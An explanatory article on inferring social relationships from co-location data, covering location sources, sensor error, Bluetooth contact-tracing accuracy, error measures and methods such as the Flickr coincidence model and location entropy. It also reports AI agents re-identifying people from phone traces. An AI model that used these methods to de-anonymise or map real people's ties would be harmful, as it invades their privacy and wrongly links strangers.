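# Inferring hidden relationships from co-location data with AI

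## Co-location, social ties and the measures of error

Co-location inference means working out who knows whom from records of where people, or their phones, have been. Most phones leave such records all day with the mobile operator, apps that ask for a location and the Wi-Fi networks they pass. The idea is that people who spend time in the same area at the same moment probably have some social link. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) counts this kind of inference among the practical threats that location data pose to phone users.

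*Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?* (Malik, Doryab and colleagues, 2020) examines how accurately one can tell from location patterns alone whether two members of a US student fraternity are friends. The same question arises for any *tie*, meaning a real relationship between two people, such as friendship, kinship or work for the same organization.

### From records to a claim

The inference has four steps.

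1. **Location records.** Each record holds an identifier, a place and a time. Wang, Miwa and Morikawa (2020), in *Big Trajectory Data Mining*, write it as (ID, X, Y, T, A), where A stands for extras such as speed. All the records of one device, in order of time, make up its mobility trace.
2. **Co-location events.** Software compares the traces and marks every occasion on which two devices were in the same area within the same stretch of time.
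3. **A score for each pair.** The software turns a pair's events into a number. In the simplest case this is how often the two met, or for how many minutes.
4. **A claim about a tie.** If the score passes some cut-off, the software reports the pair as friends, colleagues or just associates.

The second step depends on how "same area" and "same stretch of time" are defined, a choice that people easily overlook. *Characterizing collective physical distancing in the U.S* (2022) used a grid with cells of about 38 by 19 metres and required two phones to share a cell for at least 15 consecutive minutes. The 15 minutes came from public health guidance, and the paper notes that any other duration could be used. Leng, Santistevan and Pentland (2021), in *Understanding collective regularity in human mobility as a familiar stranger phenomenon*, worked with phone records from the whole of Andorra and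 required only that two phones use the same cell tower within the same 15-minute window. Two people who count as co-located by the second definition may never have come within sight of each other. So a statement that two people "were co-located 12 times" means little without the area and the time window. *Proximity* is the stricter term, for co-location within a few metres, close enough to talk.

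In the third step, the number of pairs matters more than the number of people. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the 48 fraternity members who answered Malik and colleagues' survey made 1,128 pairs, and 1,000 people make 499,500. In most pairs the two people have nothing to do with each other, but the software scores every pair.

A fifth step, *re-identification*, is often necessary to attach a name to a record that carries only a device number. Commercial location data typically come in this form. In a complaint against the data brokers Gravy Analytics and Venntel, the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, alleged that each location signal the companies collected came with a mobile advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone to advertisers. Such a code does little to hide who the phone's owner is, because few people move about in the same way. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*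 (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) cites earlier work in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users.

Once a trace has been singled out, its owner still has to be named, which used to take a skilled analyst hours. Thees and colleagues gave this job to AI agents. They simulated three weeks of phone records around the real home and work addresses of 43 Swiss volunteers, and the agents searched the web for whoever lived and worked there. The agents named 18 of the 43 correctly and one wrongly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. A claim about a tie between two people may require naming both, however. If the agents' success with each person were independent, they would name both members of fewer than one pair in five.

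### Where the records come from

Some devices, such as GPS units in taxis, report their location at fixed intervals. Most other sources record a person's location only at events such as a call, a payment or a tap of a travel card, so they don't show where the person was in between. Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 118 papers on human mobility in *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* and compiled most of the figures below. The range for operators comes from *Urban Mobility* (2022), and the entry on cameras comes from *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), a white paper by Flock, which sells the cameras.

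| Source | When it makes a record | How precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile operator | At calls and texts; in newer records also when the phone uses data or signals to a tower | The area of one tower, from tens of metres in cities to tens of kilometres in the countryside |
| App and advertising data | When an app obtains the phone's location, at irregular intervals | About 10 to 100 m with GPS |
| Wi-Fi | When a device joins or leaves a network, or scans for one | A room or a building |
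| Bluetooth | At intervals that an app sets | About 10 m |
| Check-ins and geotagged posts | When the user posts | About 10 to 100 m |
| Travel smart cards | On boarding, and in some cities on leaving | The vehicle or station |
| Number-plate cameras | When a vehicle passes the camera | The camera's fixed position; the record is of the car and not of who is in it |

App data have many gaps, though they look like the best source for the purpose because they cover whole countries with GPS precision. Gravy Analytics and Venntel claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from around a billion phones, or about 17 per phone. *Reliable Geofence Activation with Sparse and Sporadic Location Measurements* (Nguyen and Krumm, 2022) found a median gap of about 8.5 minutes between consecutive locations in one day of commercially sold data for 1,000 random users. In the dataset used in *Recovering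 Individual-Level Activity Sequences from Location-Based Service Data* (Luo and Xiong, 2025), only 235,809 of 1.73 million devices, or about 14%, were active for at least 8 different hours over a 7-day period. Two friends can therefore spend an evening together without leaving a co-location in the data, because one of their phones sent no location.

Researchers who recruit volunteers can get much denser records. *Offline Behaviors of Online Friends* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2018) used data from about 1,000 students in Copenhagen whose phones logged their location and nearby Bluetooth devices every five minutes and scanned for Wi-Fi every 15 seconds. But Malik and colleagues had to discard their volunteers' Bluetooth data because the phones' operating systems no longer gave apps the fixed address that one phone could use to recognize another.

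Unlike the other sources, number-plate cameras track cars, and only in places that have a camera. Their records are still enough to show co-location. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Flock offers police a "Convoy Search" for vehicles that its cameras frequently record together.

### Being near someone and knowing them

Even if the records are perfect, two people who stand within a few metres of each other every weekday at 8:10 may be a couple or may just take the same bus.

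The psychologist Stanley Milgram described the second case in 1972 and called such people *familiar strangers*. They observe each other, do so repeatedly, and don't interact. Leng and colleagues applied these three criteria to phone records by looking for pairs of phones that used the same tower in the same 15-minute window more than once, with no call or text message between them. They admit that the last criterion is imperfect. Colleagues who talk every day but have never exchanged numbers would count as familiar strangers.

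Familiar strangers are extremely common. *Understanding metropolitan patterns of daily encounters* (Sun, Axhausen and colleagues, 2013) used a week of travel-card records from 2.9 million bus passengers in Singapore and counted an encounter whenever two people were on the same bus at the same time. On weekdays alone, 18.7 million pairs met more than once, averaging about 2.5 encounters each. Roughly three quarters of the repeat encounters came a whole number of days after the previous one. This happens because people with regular habits meet others with regular habits, and passengers with more regular trips met the same people more often. It is therefore hard to infer a social tie from repeated co-location, because commuting repeatedly brings together people who have no tie.

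Co-location data also misses friends who rarely or never meet. According to Malik and colleagues, the sociologist jimi adams objected to an early attempt to predict friendship from phone proximity because there are "close strangers and distant friends", and a method that relies on co-location gets both wrong. How many friends are distant depends on what one counts as a friend. In Copenhagen, 73% of the students who were friends on Facebook met at least once during March 2014, but only 35% spent an hour or more together that month. Among students who phoned each other, 93% met. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) describes work in which people who called each other had almost always met at least once within a year. This supports the idea that friends meet, but one meeting in a year is not enough to infer a relationship.

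In the Copenhagen data for February 2014, 72,570 pairs of students were near each other at some point, while 412 pairs phoned each other. Many students hardly used ordinary calls, so 412 undercounts friendships, but even pairs of Facebook friends were only about a tenth as numerous as pairs who met. The students all attended the same university, where lectures and canteens bring people together whether or not they like each other.

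Co-location is still informative about social ties. In Andorra, pairs of familiar strangers who met more often had fewer intermediaries between them in the phone-call network. This pattern vanished when Leng and colleagues randomly shuffled the network distances. Co-location shifts the odds of a tie, sometimes a lot, but it doesn't show whether or how the two people interacted. *Encounter-Driven City-Scale Human Mobility Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates encounters in a city, states in its ethics statement that its co-presence labels should not be read as evidence of conversation, shared intent or private social behaviour.

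### Counting the errors

To measure how often a method is right, researchers need *ground truth*, a record of the real ties. Malik and colleagues asked the fraternity members who their friends were. Sapiezynski and colleagues used Facebook friendships, Facebook comments, calls and text messages, and found surprisingly little overlap between the pairs who commented on each other's Facebook content and the pairs who called or texted. A method's score therefore depends partly on which record of ties researchers check it against.

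To illustrate the scoring, suppose there are 1,000 pairs of people, about as many as a group of 45 can form, and 20 of the pairs are friends. A method uses their co-location data to classify 65 pairs as friends.

| | Friends | Not friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method reports a tie | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Method reports no tie | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow directly from the table:

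- The *base rate* is the share of all pairs that really are tied: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- *Recall* is the share of real ties that the method reports: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of untied pairs that the method wrongly reports: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of reported ties that are real: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The 49 pairs in the upper row are *false associations*, pairs that the method reports as tied although no tie exists. For a person whose name appears on the list, precision matters most, and here three out of four names are wrong. Yet the method was right about 947 of the 1,000 pairs, so its developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%. One published method with a reported accuracy of 95% had a precision of about one third. Accuracy is nearly worthless when ties are rare, because a program that always answered "not friends"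 would be right 98% of the time.

Two further measures each summarize performance in one number. The *AUC*, short for area under the curve, is the probability that the method scores a random tied pair above a random untied pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In the example, 20 friend pairs can be matched with 980 other pairs in 19,600 ways. The method scores the friend pair higher in 16 × 931 = 14,896 of these matches and scores both pairs the same in 4,508, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (14,896 + 2,254) / 19,600, or 0.875. A real method produces graded scores instead of a yes or no, but its AUC is calculated the same way.

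The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, uses all four inner cells of the table and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. To compute it, multiply the two cells with right answers, subtract the product of the two cells with wrong answers, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. In the example:

$$MCC = \frac{16 \times 931 - 49 \times 4}{\sqrt{65 \times 935 \times 20 \times 980}}$$

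That comes to 14,700 / 34,514, or about 0.43, which looks a good deal less impressive than an AUC of 0.875.

The difference matters when the group grows. Suppose the 20 pairs of friends and the method stay the same, but strangers are added until there are 10,000 pairs. Recall is still 80% and the false-positive rate is still 5%, so the AUC is still 0.875. But 5% of the 9,980 untied pairs is 499 false associations, against the same 16 correctly identified ties. Precision drops to about 3% and the MCC to about 0.15, even though the method distinguishes friends from strangers as well as before. Sapiezynski and colleagues reported both measures because a method can have a good AUC and still mistake many non-friends for friends.

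### "Emergent" abilities

Most of the methods so far are software written for location analysis. A *general AI system* is a model or agent built for many tasks, and when such a system turns out to infer ties from location records, people may call the ability *emergent*. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find that researchers mostly use the word for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In their example, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% in a model with 13 billion parameters to 80% in one with 175 billion. Other researchers use the word for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Krakauer and colleagues dislike both uses and would reserve the word for cases where the network forms new, simpler internal representations of its task.

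For co-location, the relevant sense of "emergent" is that a general AI system has an ability nobody built it to have, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, gives an example from April 2025, when people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly.

Many cases mix emergent and designed abilities. Thees and colleagues ran their agents on a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, inside a tool made for programmers. But they also wrote a seven-stage procedure for the agents to follow and refined its instructions on six test traces, so the agents' ability to match phones to names was only partly emergent.

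## How phone records show that two people were in the same place

Phones record satellite signals, cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or the Bluetooth signals of other phones. Software uses these records to infer that two phones were near each other, then looks for relationships based on these co-locations. Mistakes in inferring co-locations carry over into the rest of the analysis.

### What each sensor measures

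**GPS** lets a phone calculate its position from how long timed satellite signals take to arrive. Under an open sky, the position is usually accurate to within about five metres. Between tall buildings, the signals bounce off walls and the error can grow to tens of metres. Indoors, a phone may get no GPS position.

An operator's records show which cell tower handled a phone, so they locate the phone only to within the area that tower serves, which can extend for tens of kilometres in the countryside. Two phones on the same table can also connect to different towers.

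A phone regularly scans for nearby Wi-Fi routers and records each one's identifier and signal strength. Software can look up where those routers are, which usually places the phone within some tens of metres. It can also compare the scan results from two phones directly, without locating the routers.

**Bluetooth** records show that two phones were close to each other, but not where they were. Each phone broadcasts short messages called beacons, which other phones pick up, typically within 5 to 10 metres.

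### Choosing the area and the time window

Here is an invented example with two phones. The positions are in metres east and north of a street corner.

| Time | Phone A | Phone B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 100 E, 200 N | 340 E, 380 N | 300 m |
| 12:15 | 100 E, 200 N | 220 E, 290 N | 150 m |
| 12:30 | 100 E, 200 N | 148 E, 236 N | 60 m |
| 12:45 | 100 E, 200 N | 420 E, 440 N | 400 m |
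| 13:00 | 420 E, 440 N | 180 E, 120 N | 400 m |

If "same area" means within 500 metres, the phones were together at all five times, so their owners seem to have spent an hour together. With a 100-metre limit, the phones were together only at 12:30, and with a 20-metre limit they were never together.

The time window matters as much as the distance limit. If the software also accepts records up to 15 minutes apart, it counts the phones as together even with a 20-metre limit, because phone B was at 420 E, 440 N at 12:45 and phone A was at the same spot at 13:00. The spot may be a café that one customer left before the other arrived.

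A wide area lets in more strangers. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers 625 times as much ground as one of 20 metres, and in a city centre it can hold thousands of people. But a narrow area loses real meetings, because the recorded positions are themselves wrong. Suppose two friends share a table and each phone's position is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of σ metres both north–south and east–west. If the errors are independent, the probability that the two recorded positions lie more than d metres apart is

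$$P = e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$$

With σ at 10 metres and a limit of 20 metres, the software would miss 37% of the moments the friends spend at the same table. It would miss 2% with σ at 5 metres and 78% with σ at 20 metres. The real miss rates are probably lower, since two phones at one table receive many of the same reflected signals and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Fixed grids add their own errors. In the US distancing study, which used cells of 38 by 19 metres, two phones in opposite corners of a cell count as together although they are 42 metres apart, while two phones a metre apart on either side of a cell border do not. Gaps in the data also cause errors. Phones in the commercial data described earlier typically go 8.5 minutes between records, so a five-minute window will often contain a record from only one of two phones that are together.

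How close two phones must be to count as together depends on the purpose. A limit of 500 metres is enough to find which phones were at the same stadium, but finding out who talked to whom requires a limit of a few metres, and neither GPS nor cell towers can reliably locate phones that precisely.

### Comparing Wi-Fi lists

Wi-Fi data can show more precisely than phone companies' call records whether two people were close together. *Inferring Person-to-person Proximity Using WiFi Signals* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2016) used a year of data from about 800 students in the Copenhagen study, who all carried the same model of phone. For each pair of students, the researchers compared the lists of nearby routers that the two phones had recorded within 300 seconds of each other. They used these lists to try to predict whether the phones had detected each other by Bluetooth, which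 they took to mean that the phones were within about 10 metres. They ruled out call records for this task as too coarse in both space and time.

The best single clue was the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of routers on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two phones each list eight routers and six of them are the same, there are ten different routers and the similarity is 0.6. Alone, it gave an AUC of 0.84. A model that also used signal strengths reached 0.88, and adding the number of other students who had been near the shared routers raised the AUC to 0.89. Adding the time of the week and whether the students were on campus did not improve it further.

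The 0.88 model needs only the two people's own lists, not a map of routers or data about anyone else. At the time, most Android apps could read the phone's Wi-Fi scans freely. They needed a location permission starting with Android 6.0.

The method is less accurate in places with many routers. Its AUC was above 0.9 in places with few or a moderate number of routers and about 0.85 in places with the most. The more routers two phones detected in total, the less likely it was that their owners were close together, because routers are densest where crowds are. Nearly all real meetings (99%) involved at least one shared router, so a meeting can usually be ruled out when two phones have none in common. A single shared router is weak evidence of a meeting, because only 31% of the pairs who shared a router were close to each other.

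That 31% also inflates the F1 score of 0.73 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which the researchers reported alongside the AUC. Because almost a third of the pairs were close, calling every pair close would already score 0.47. The researchers had also excluded the hours in which a student's phone detected nobody by Bluetooth. In a city, most people who share a router with someone are strangers passing by, so a much smaller share of pairs would be close and precision would be lower.

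Shorter distances are harder to detect. *On the Feasibility of COVID-19 Proximity Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Signals* (Moayeri, Li and Shi, 2022) describes a later attempt to tell from Wi-Fi lists whether two devices were within 2 metres. Its balanced accuracy was about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Bluetooth signal strength as a measure of distance

Sapiezynski and colleagues used Bluetooth as their ground truth, but Bluetooth is unreliable. Most of what researchers know about its unreliability comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Google and Apple built a system called Exposure Notification into their phones, and dozens of countries based contact-tracing apps on it. The apps had to recognize a close contact, typically 15 minutes within 2 metres, from the strength of the Bluetooth signal between two phones.

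The idea is that a radio signal weakens as it travels. The standard model is

$$P_R = P_0 - 10\,\alpha \log_{10} R + X$$

where P_R is the received strength in decibels (dB), P_0 the strength at one metre, R the distance in metres, α the rate at which the signal fades and X a random error. Every 10 dB is a tenfold change in power.

Moayeri and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, fitted this model to 144,581 readings. They collected the readings over five weeks with two small devices on tripods, sometimes with a clear line between them and sometimes with a wall or a person in the way. They found α = 1.3, which means that the signal weakens by about 4 dB when the distance doubles. But the random error had a standard deviation of about 11 dB, so it easily hides the effect of distance.

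The individual causes were just as large:

- A person standing close to one of the devices, on the line between them, cost 11.6 dB on average. In the fitted model that is the same loss as moving the devices almost eight times further apart.
- Turning both devices to face the ceiling instead of each other cost 10 dB, because antennas send and receive better in some directions than others.
- A metal wall weakened the signal by about 20 dB more than a glass one.

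All of these make close phones look distant. Metal can also make distant phones look close, because it reflects radio waves and keeps the signal strong across a whole room or vehicle. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory separated some of these effects by moving phones around a hangar on robotic mannequins, whose foam skin absorbed radio waves about as well as a human body. *Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) Data Collection for COVID-19 Exposure Notification* (Schiefelbein, Gervin and colleagues, 2022) reports that signal loss tracked distance fairly well as long as no body blocked the path. A body in the path mattered more than whether the phone was in a pocket or a bag.

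**On a tram and a bus.** The apps could have helped most on public transport, because passengers can't name the strangers they sat beside. For *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (2020), Leith and Farrell seated seven volunteers with identical phones in a Dublin tram for three 15-minute sessions, changing seats between sessions. This gave 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them within 2 metres. They then applied the rules that three national apps used to decide when to send an alert. The decibel figures measure signal loss, so a low number means a strong signal.

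| App | Sends an alert when | Alerts, pairs within 2 m | Alerts, pairs further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | Minutes below 50 dB, plus half the minutes at 50–55 dB, exceed 15 | 0% | 0% |
| German | Minutes below 55 dB, plus half the minutes at 55–63 dB, exceed 10 | 9% | 9% |
| Italian | Minutes below 73 dB exceed 15 | about 50% | about 50% |

(Their abstract credits the German rule with no alerts at all, which is what they found with a 15-minute limit; the German app used 10 minutes.)

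In every row, the rule treated close and distant pairs alike, so it did no better than choosing passengers at random. The Italian rule looks the most sensitive only because it accepted almost any signal the phones could receive, since beacons with a signal loss above about 75 dB generally didn't get through. Loosening a threshold increased both correct and false alerts. Changing who sat in a seat, and so who held the phone and how, could shift the signal by 10 dB in either direction.

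Detection was worse on a stationary double-decker bus. In a second, similarly titled paper, Leith and Farrell (2021) collected 60 pairs of phone positions, all within 2 metres for 15 minutes. The Swiss rule detected none of them. A simpler threshold rule detected 5%, or 8% if it required only 10 minutes of contact. No pair was further apart, so the bus test couldn't measure how often the rules would raise false alarms. Both tests were small and used only Android phones.

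*An Empirical Evaluation of Bluetooth-based Decentralized Contact Tracing in Crowds* (2020) reports that an app with a 2-metre threshold detected 16 of 67 proximity events, or 24%. Without a distance threshold it detected 19, so misjudged distance didn't cause most of the misses. The app did better on long contacts and recorded 63% of those that lasted an hour in a room with 50 participants and more than 150 other people. Moayeri and colleagues also cite an 11-day trial of Singapore's TraceTogether app in a hospital, where the app recorded 6.5% of the contacts in the patients' medical records and a dedicated tracking system recorded 95.3%. At that time the app couldn't record a contact between an iPhone and an Android phone.

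**The NIST challenge.** In 2020 NIST invited researchers to do better with machine learning, in a competition called "Too Close for Too Long". Entrants received Bluetooth signal strengths and readings from the phones' motion sensors, and had to decide whether two phones were within a given distance. The phones were between 0.9 and 4.5 metres apart. In the published results, a method's score is roughly the share of close events it misses plus the share of distant events it wrongly calls close, so 0 is perfect and a method that calls everything close gets 1.

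The best entry, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, scored 0.555. A system would get about that score if, for example, it missed 28% of the close events and wrongly flagged 28% of the others as close.

Later teams reported far better scores on the same data (lower is better). Ramamoorthy, Itangayenda and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Contact Tracing using Bluetooth Low Energy Signals and IMU Sensor Readings*, reached 0.071, and Singhal, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Digital Contact Tracing*, reached 0.05. These scores probably don't mean the problem is solved. When Ramamoorthy and colleagues removed all the Bluetooth data from their model, it did very slightly better. They suspect that the motion sensor data encodes the distance, but an accelerometer can't detect another phone, so a likelier explanation is that the models learned how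 the testers worked. Singhal and colleagues describe a tester who walked away from the other phone in fixed steps and turned 45 degrees every 15 seconds, which passengers on a real tram don't do. Both teams also trained partly on files from the same collection as the test files. Singhal and colleagues' score worsened from 0.05 to 0.22 without a label showing whether a file had two possible answers or four, and data from real passengers has no such label.

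In Moayeri and colleagues' own evaluation, their best method, which also used a walking-speed limit of about 1.4 metres per second, detected 63% of the close moments at a false-alarm rate of 25%. At those rates, if one in ten readings came from a truly close pair, only about 22% of the moments it flagged would be real. Averaging ten readings instead of three hardly improved their simpler detector, presumably because a wall that blocks one reading also blocks the next.

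Newer phones also carry ultra-wideband radio, which measures distance to within 10 to 20 centimetres. That would remove most of the distance error. But the signal passes through some walls, so two people on opposite sides of one would still appear to be standing together.

### Real information in noisy data

Bluetooth records still have some value despite these problems. The best evidence comes from the NHS COVID-19 app, the official contact-tracing app in England and Wales. From its launch in September 2020 to the end of that year, it sent about 1.7 million alerts. About 6% of the people who received one went on to develop symptoms and test positive, a rate similar to that among close contacts whom human tracers had found.

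Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, then studied how the risk varied. They analysed 7 million contacts whom the app had alerted between April 2021 and February 2022, about 240,000 of whom later reported a positive test. The app divided each exposure into windows of up to 30 minutes and scored each window by multiplying how close the phones were, how long the window lasted and how infectious the other person was likely to be. The closeness factor was constant up to 1 metre and then fell with the square of the distance, so an hour at 4 metres added up to the same score as 15 minutes at 2 metres.

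The score turned out to track real infections closely:

- The probability that a contact caught the virus and reported it rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour at first, and kept rising more slowly over several days.
- Longer exposures at greater distances carried a risk similar to shorter ones close up.
- Half of all exposures lasted under about 40 minutes, but the median exposure that led to an infection lasted 6 hours.

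This and the tram results can both be true because the studies asked different questions. Leith and Farrell tested whether the signal could classify one pair of passengers correctly, while Ferretti and colleagues tested whether higher scores went with more infections across millions of people, where random errors largely cancel out. Duration also predicted infection better than distance did, and it is easier to measure because the phones only have to keep detecting each other. The best predictions for individual contacts still had an AUC of only 0.73, partly because many people who spend hours near a case don't get infected.

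The study measured infection, and the researchers had no record of who knew whom. They sorted contacts into likely contexts by time alone. Anyone exposed for at least 8 hours in one day counted as a household contact, and others exposed on several days counted as recurring contacts. Household contacts made up 6% of all contacts and 41% of infections, while recurring contacts made up 14% and 24%. The remaining 80% or so of contacts involved less than 8 hours on a single day. If a method treated every Bluetooth contact as a relationship, most of the pairs it identified would have been near each other on only one day.

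### Who holds the list of contacts

A contact-tracing system has to identify the people who were near an infected person before it can warn them. In early 2020, researchers and governments argued over where this identification should happen.

In a central design, an infected user's phone uploads the identifiers of the phones it has detected. The health authority's server knows which user each identifier belongs to, so it can find the contacts and alert them. In a decentralized design, the server never learns who the contacts are. The Google–Apple system works this way:

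1. Each phone generates a random key every day and derives from it a new identifier about every 10 minutes, which it broadcasts in its beacons.
2. Other phones store the identifiers they receive.
3. If a user tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its daily keys and nothing about whom it met.
4. All other phones download these keys, recompute the identifiers and check for matches themselves.

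In April 2020 about 300 scientists and security researchers signed a joint statement against designs that would let an authority reconstruct who had met whom. Each upload to a central server reveals only one infected person's contacts, but thousands of uploads reveal a large part of the network. The signatories worried that a system governments built for an epidemic would stay in place and serve other purposes. Their worry was reasonable, since Singapore's government confirmed in January 2021 that its police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations.

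Supporters of central designs also argued, reasonably, that epidemiologists need the data to learn how a disease spreads and to tune the alerts. Piotto, Di Biasi and colleagues (2021) took a centralized approach in Italy in *Evaluating Epidemiological Risk by Using Open Contact Tracing Data*. With more than 100,000 users over 8 months, they could analyse how long and how often people met and compare this with the number of infections.

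Most of the countries that adopted the Google–Apple system gave priority to privacy, including the UK, which had first planned a central app. According to *Contact Tracing Apps*, a review of privacy and autonomy in these apps, privacy was at first the system's main advertised advantage, and the system had no mechanism for recording users' locations. These protections limited what researchers could learn from the NHS data. Because nothing in the data identified a user, Ferretti and colleagues could not always tell whether two reports came from one person or two, so they kept only the unambiguous cases, about 60% of the reports. The server also never received anything about contacts with people who hadn't reported a positive test.

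The decentralized design protects only the data the app creates. A company that holds GPS or Wi-Fi records from the same phones can still search those records for co-locations.

### What the errors pass on

Sensor errors carry over into later steps. In *Evaluation of the Bluetooth-based Proximity Estimation for Automatic Exposure Determination*, Sayrafian, Cloteaux and colleagues (2022) simulated a whole contact-tracing system and found that errors in Bluetooth distance had a considerable effect on how often it wrongly classified someone as exposed. A system that infers relationships has the same problem, though it usually has data from many occasions for each pair.

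Repeated observations greatly reduce the effect of random errors. A method that detects only 24% of meetings, like the app in the crowd test, still has a 94% chance of detecting at least one of ten meetings. Over ten occasions, a detector with Moayeri and colleagues' rates would flag a close pair about six times and a pair who were further apart two or three times, so counting the flags would separate the two kinds of pair fairly well.

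But this only works if the errors are independent, and many of them aren't. Two neighbours who have never spoken might charge their phones every night on either side of a thin wall. GPS can't separate them, and their router lists are nearly identical. In Moayeri and colleagues' tests, a plasterboard wall weakened the Bluetooth signal by only about 10 dB more than glass did, less than a person standing in the way. The error repeats for eight hours a night, so more data only makes the false meeting look more convincing. Under the 8-hour rule that Ferretti and colleagues used, the two could even be classed as members of the same household.

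## How algorithms separate meetings from coincidence

The simplest way to score a pair of phones is to count their co-locations, but two phones can be together hundreds of times and still belong to strangers. Pham, Shahabi and Liu, in *EBM* (2013), describe two people who study in the same library at the same hours every day and may not even know each other. Over 250 working days, they have 250 co-locations. Two friends who meet twice at one friend's home have only two, so a ranking by count puts the library pair far ahead.

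A better score depends on how unlikely the co-locations would be if the two people didn't know each other. For example, two strangers are much more likely to be in the same busy library than in the same living room. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate this likelihood, so they wrongly identify different strangers as friends.

### Coincidences on Flickr

The best-known early study is *Inferring Social Ties from Geographic Coincidences* (2010), by David Crandall, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It used some 38 million photos that about half a million people had uploaded to Flickr, according to Cornell University's announcement, *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010). Each photo had a time and a place, with the place either recorded by the camera's GPS or marked on a map by the user. Users' Flickr contact lists served as the ground truth.

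The researchers divided the Earth into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, roughly 80 km to a side at middle latitudes. For each pair of users, they counted the cells in which both had taken a photo on the same day. Each cell counted only once, so two Londoners who photographed their city every weekend for a year would score 1.

Knight's *New Scientist* report, *Online photo coincidences betray your friends*, gives the probabilities in this table. The likelihood ratios follow from them.

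| Cells shared on the same day | Probability that the pair are Flickr contacts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (a random pair) | 0.0134% | 1 |
| 3 | about 5% | about 390 |
| 5 | nearly 60% | about 11,000 |

A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among tied pairs than among untied ones. It equals the odds of a tie given the evidence divided by the odds for a random pair. A random pair has odds of about 1 to 7,460 of being contacts. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19, about 390 times higher, and a 60% probability is odds of 3 to 2, about 11,000 times higher. Knight's figure of 5,000 times for the last row is lower because it compares probabilities instead of odds. Smaller cells and shorter time spans gave even higher probabilities.

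The team also built a simple model to explain why so few coincidences can be such strong evidence. The model world has N cells and M people, each with exactly one friend. Every day, each pair of friends goes to a randomly chosen cell together with probability β. Otherwise the two choose their cells independently. Two strangers land in the same cell with probability 1/N, while two friends do so with probability β + (1−β)/N. Each coincidence therefore multiplies the odds of friendship by

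$$\frac{\beta + (1-\beta)/N}{1/N} = \beta(N-1) + 1$$

In one illustration the team set N to 100, M to 7,500 and β to 0.05, meaning that friends travel together on one day in twenty. Each coincidence then multiplies the odds of friendship by 5.95. The odds for a random pair are 1 to 7,498. They rise to about 1 to 36, or 2.7%, after three coincidences and are about even after five. These figures leave out the days when the two are in different cells, each of which multiplies the odds by 0.95. In the real Flickr data the probability is 5% after three coincidences and nearly 60% after five, so the crude model comes fairly close. In a second version, friends share a home cell and people prefer cells near home, so friends coincide more often even when they travel separately.

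Pham and colleagues object that people almost never have exactly one friend, and they found that the model had the lowest precision of the five methods they compared. Their objection applies to the model but not to the percentages in the table, which are shares of Flickr pairs. Those shares have other biases. People may take more photos when they are out with friends, which makes coincidences look more informative than they are. Thousands of strangers uploading photos of the same concert has the opposite effect. Crandall told Knight that measuring such effects remained a challenge, and that the percentages were probably too low because many users hid their contact lists or didn't use them.

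The researchers controlled for some biases. They compared photos only with contacts who had linked up before a certain date, in case people became contacts because they had photographed the same sight. They also allowed for friends who uploaded the same photos, and for the possibility that people with many contacts tag more of their photos with a place.

Very few pairs ever reach five coincidences. *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility* covers people in New York and Tokyo who used the app Foursquare to "check in", or post where they were. The number of pairs with n coincidences fell roughly as 1/n³. If that rule held exactly, about 64 of every 1,000 pairs who coincided at least once would do so three times or more, and only 20 would do so five times or more. These coincidences were at most 200 metres apart and could repeat at one place, so the numbers on Flickr would differ.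 Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern on Gowalla, another check-in network, where only 4.3% of the 996,621 pairs who had ever coincided did so more than three times. A method that requires five coincidences can therefore miss most friendships, even if it is right about the pairs it reports.

### Location entropy

In the Flickr model every cell is equally likely, so a coincidence in central Paris is as informative as one in a remote valley. Justin Cranshaw and colleagues introduced a measure in 2010 that corrects this, called *location entropy*. It describes how many different people visit a place and how evenly the visits are spread among them. If P(u,l) is the share of all recorded visits to place l that person u made, the location entropy is

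$$H_l = -\sum_{u} P_{u,l} \ln P_{u,l}$$

If N people visit a place equally often, its entropy is ln N. A station with 10,000 such visitors has an entropy of 9.2, and a flat where only the two residents go has an entropy of 0.69. The total number of visits doesn't matter, so the flat's entropy is still 0.69 if each resident checks in a thousand times.

Pham and colleagues use this to give each co-location a weight. Their *weighted frequency* for two people i and j is

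$$F_{ij} = \sum_{l} c_{ij,l}\, e^{-H_l}$$

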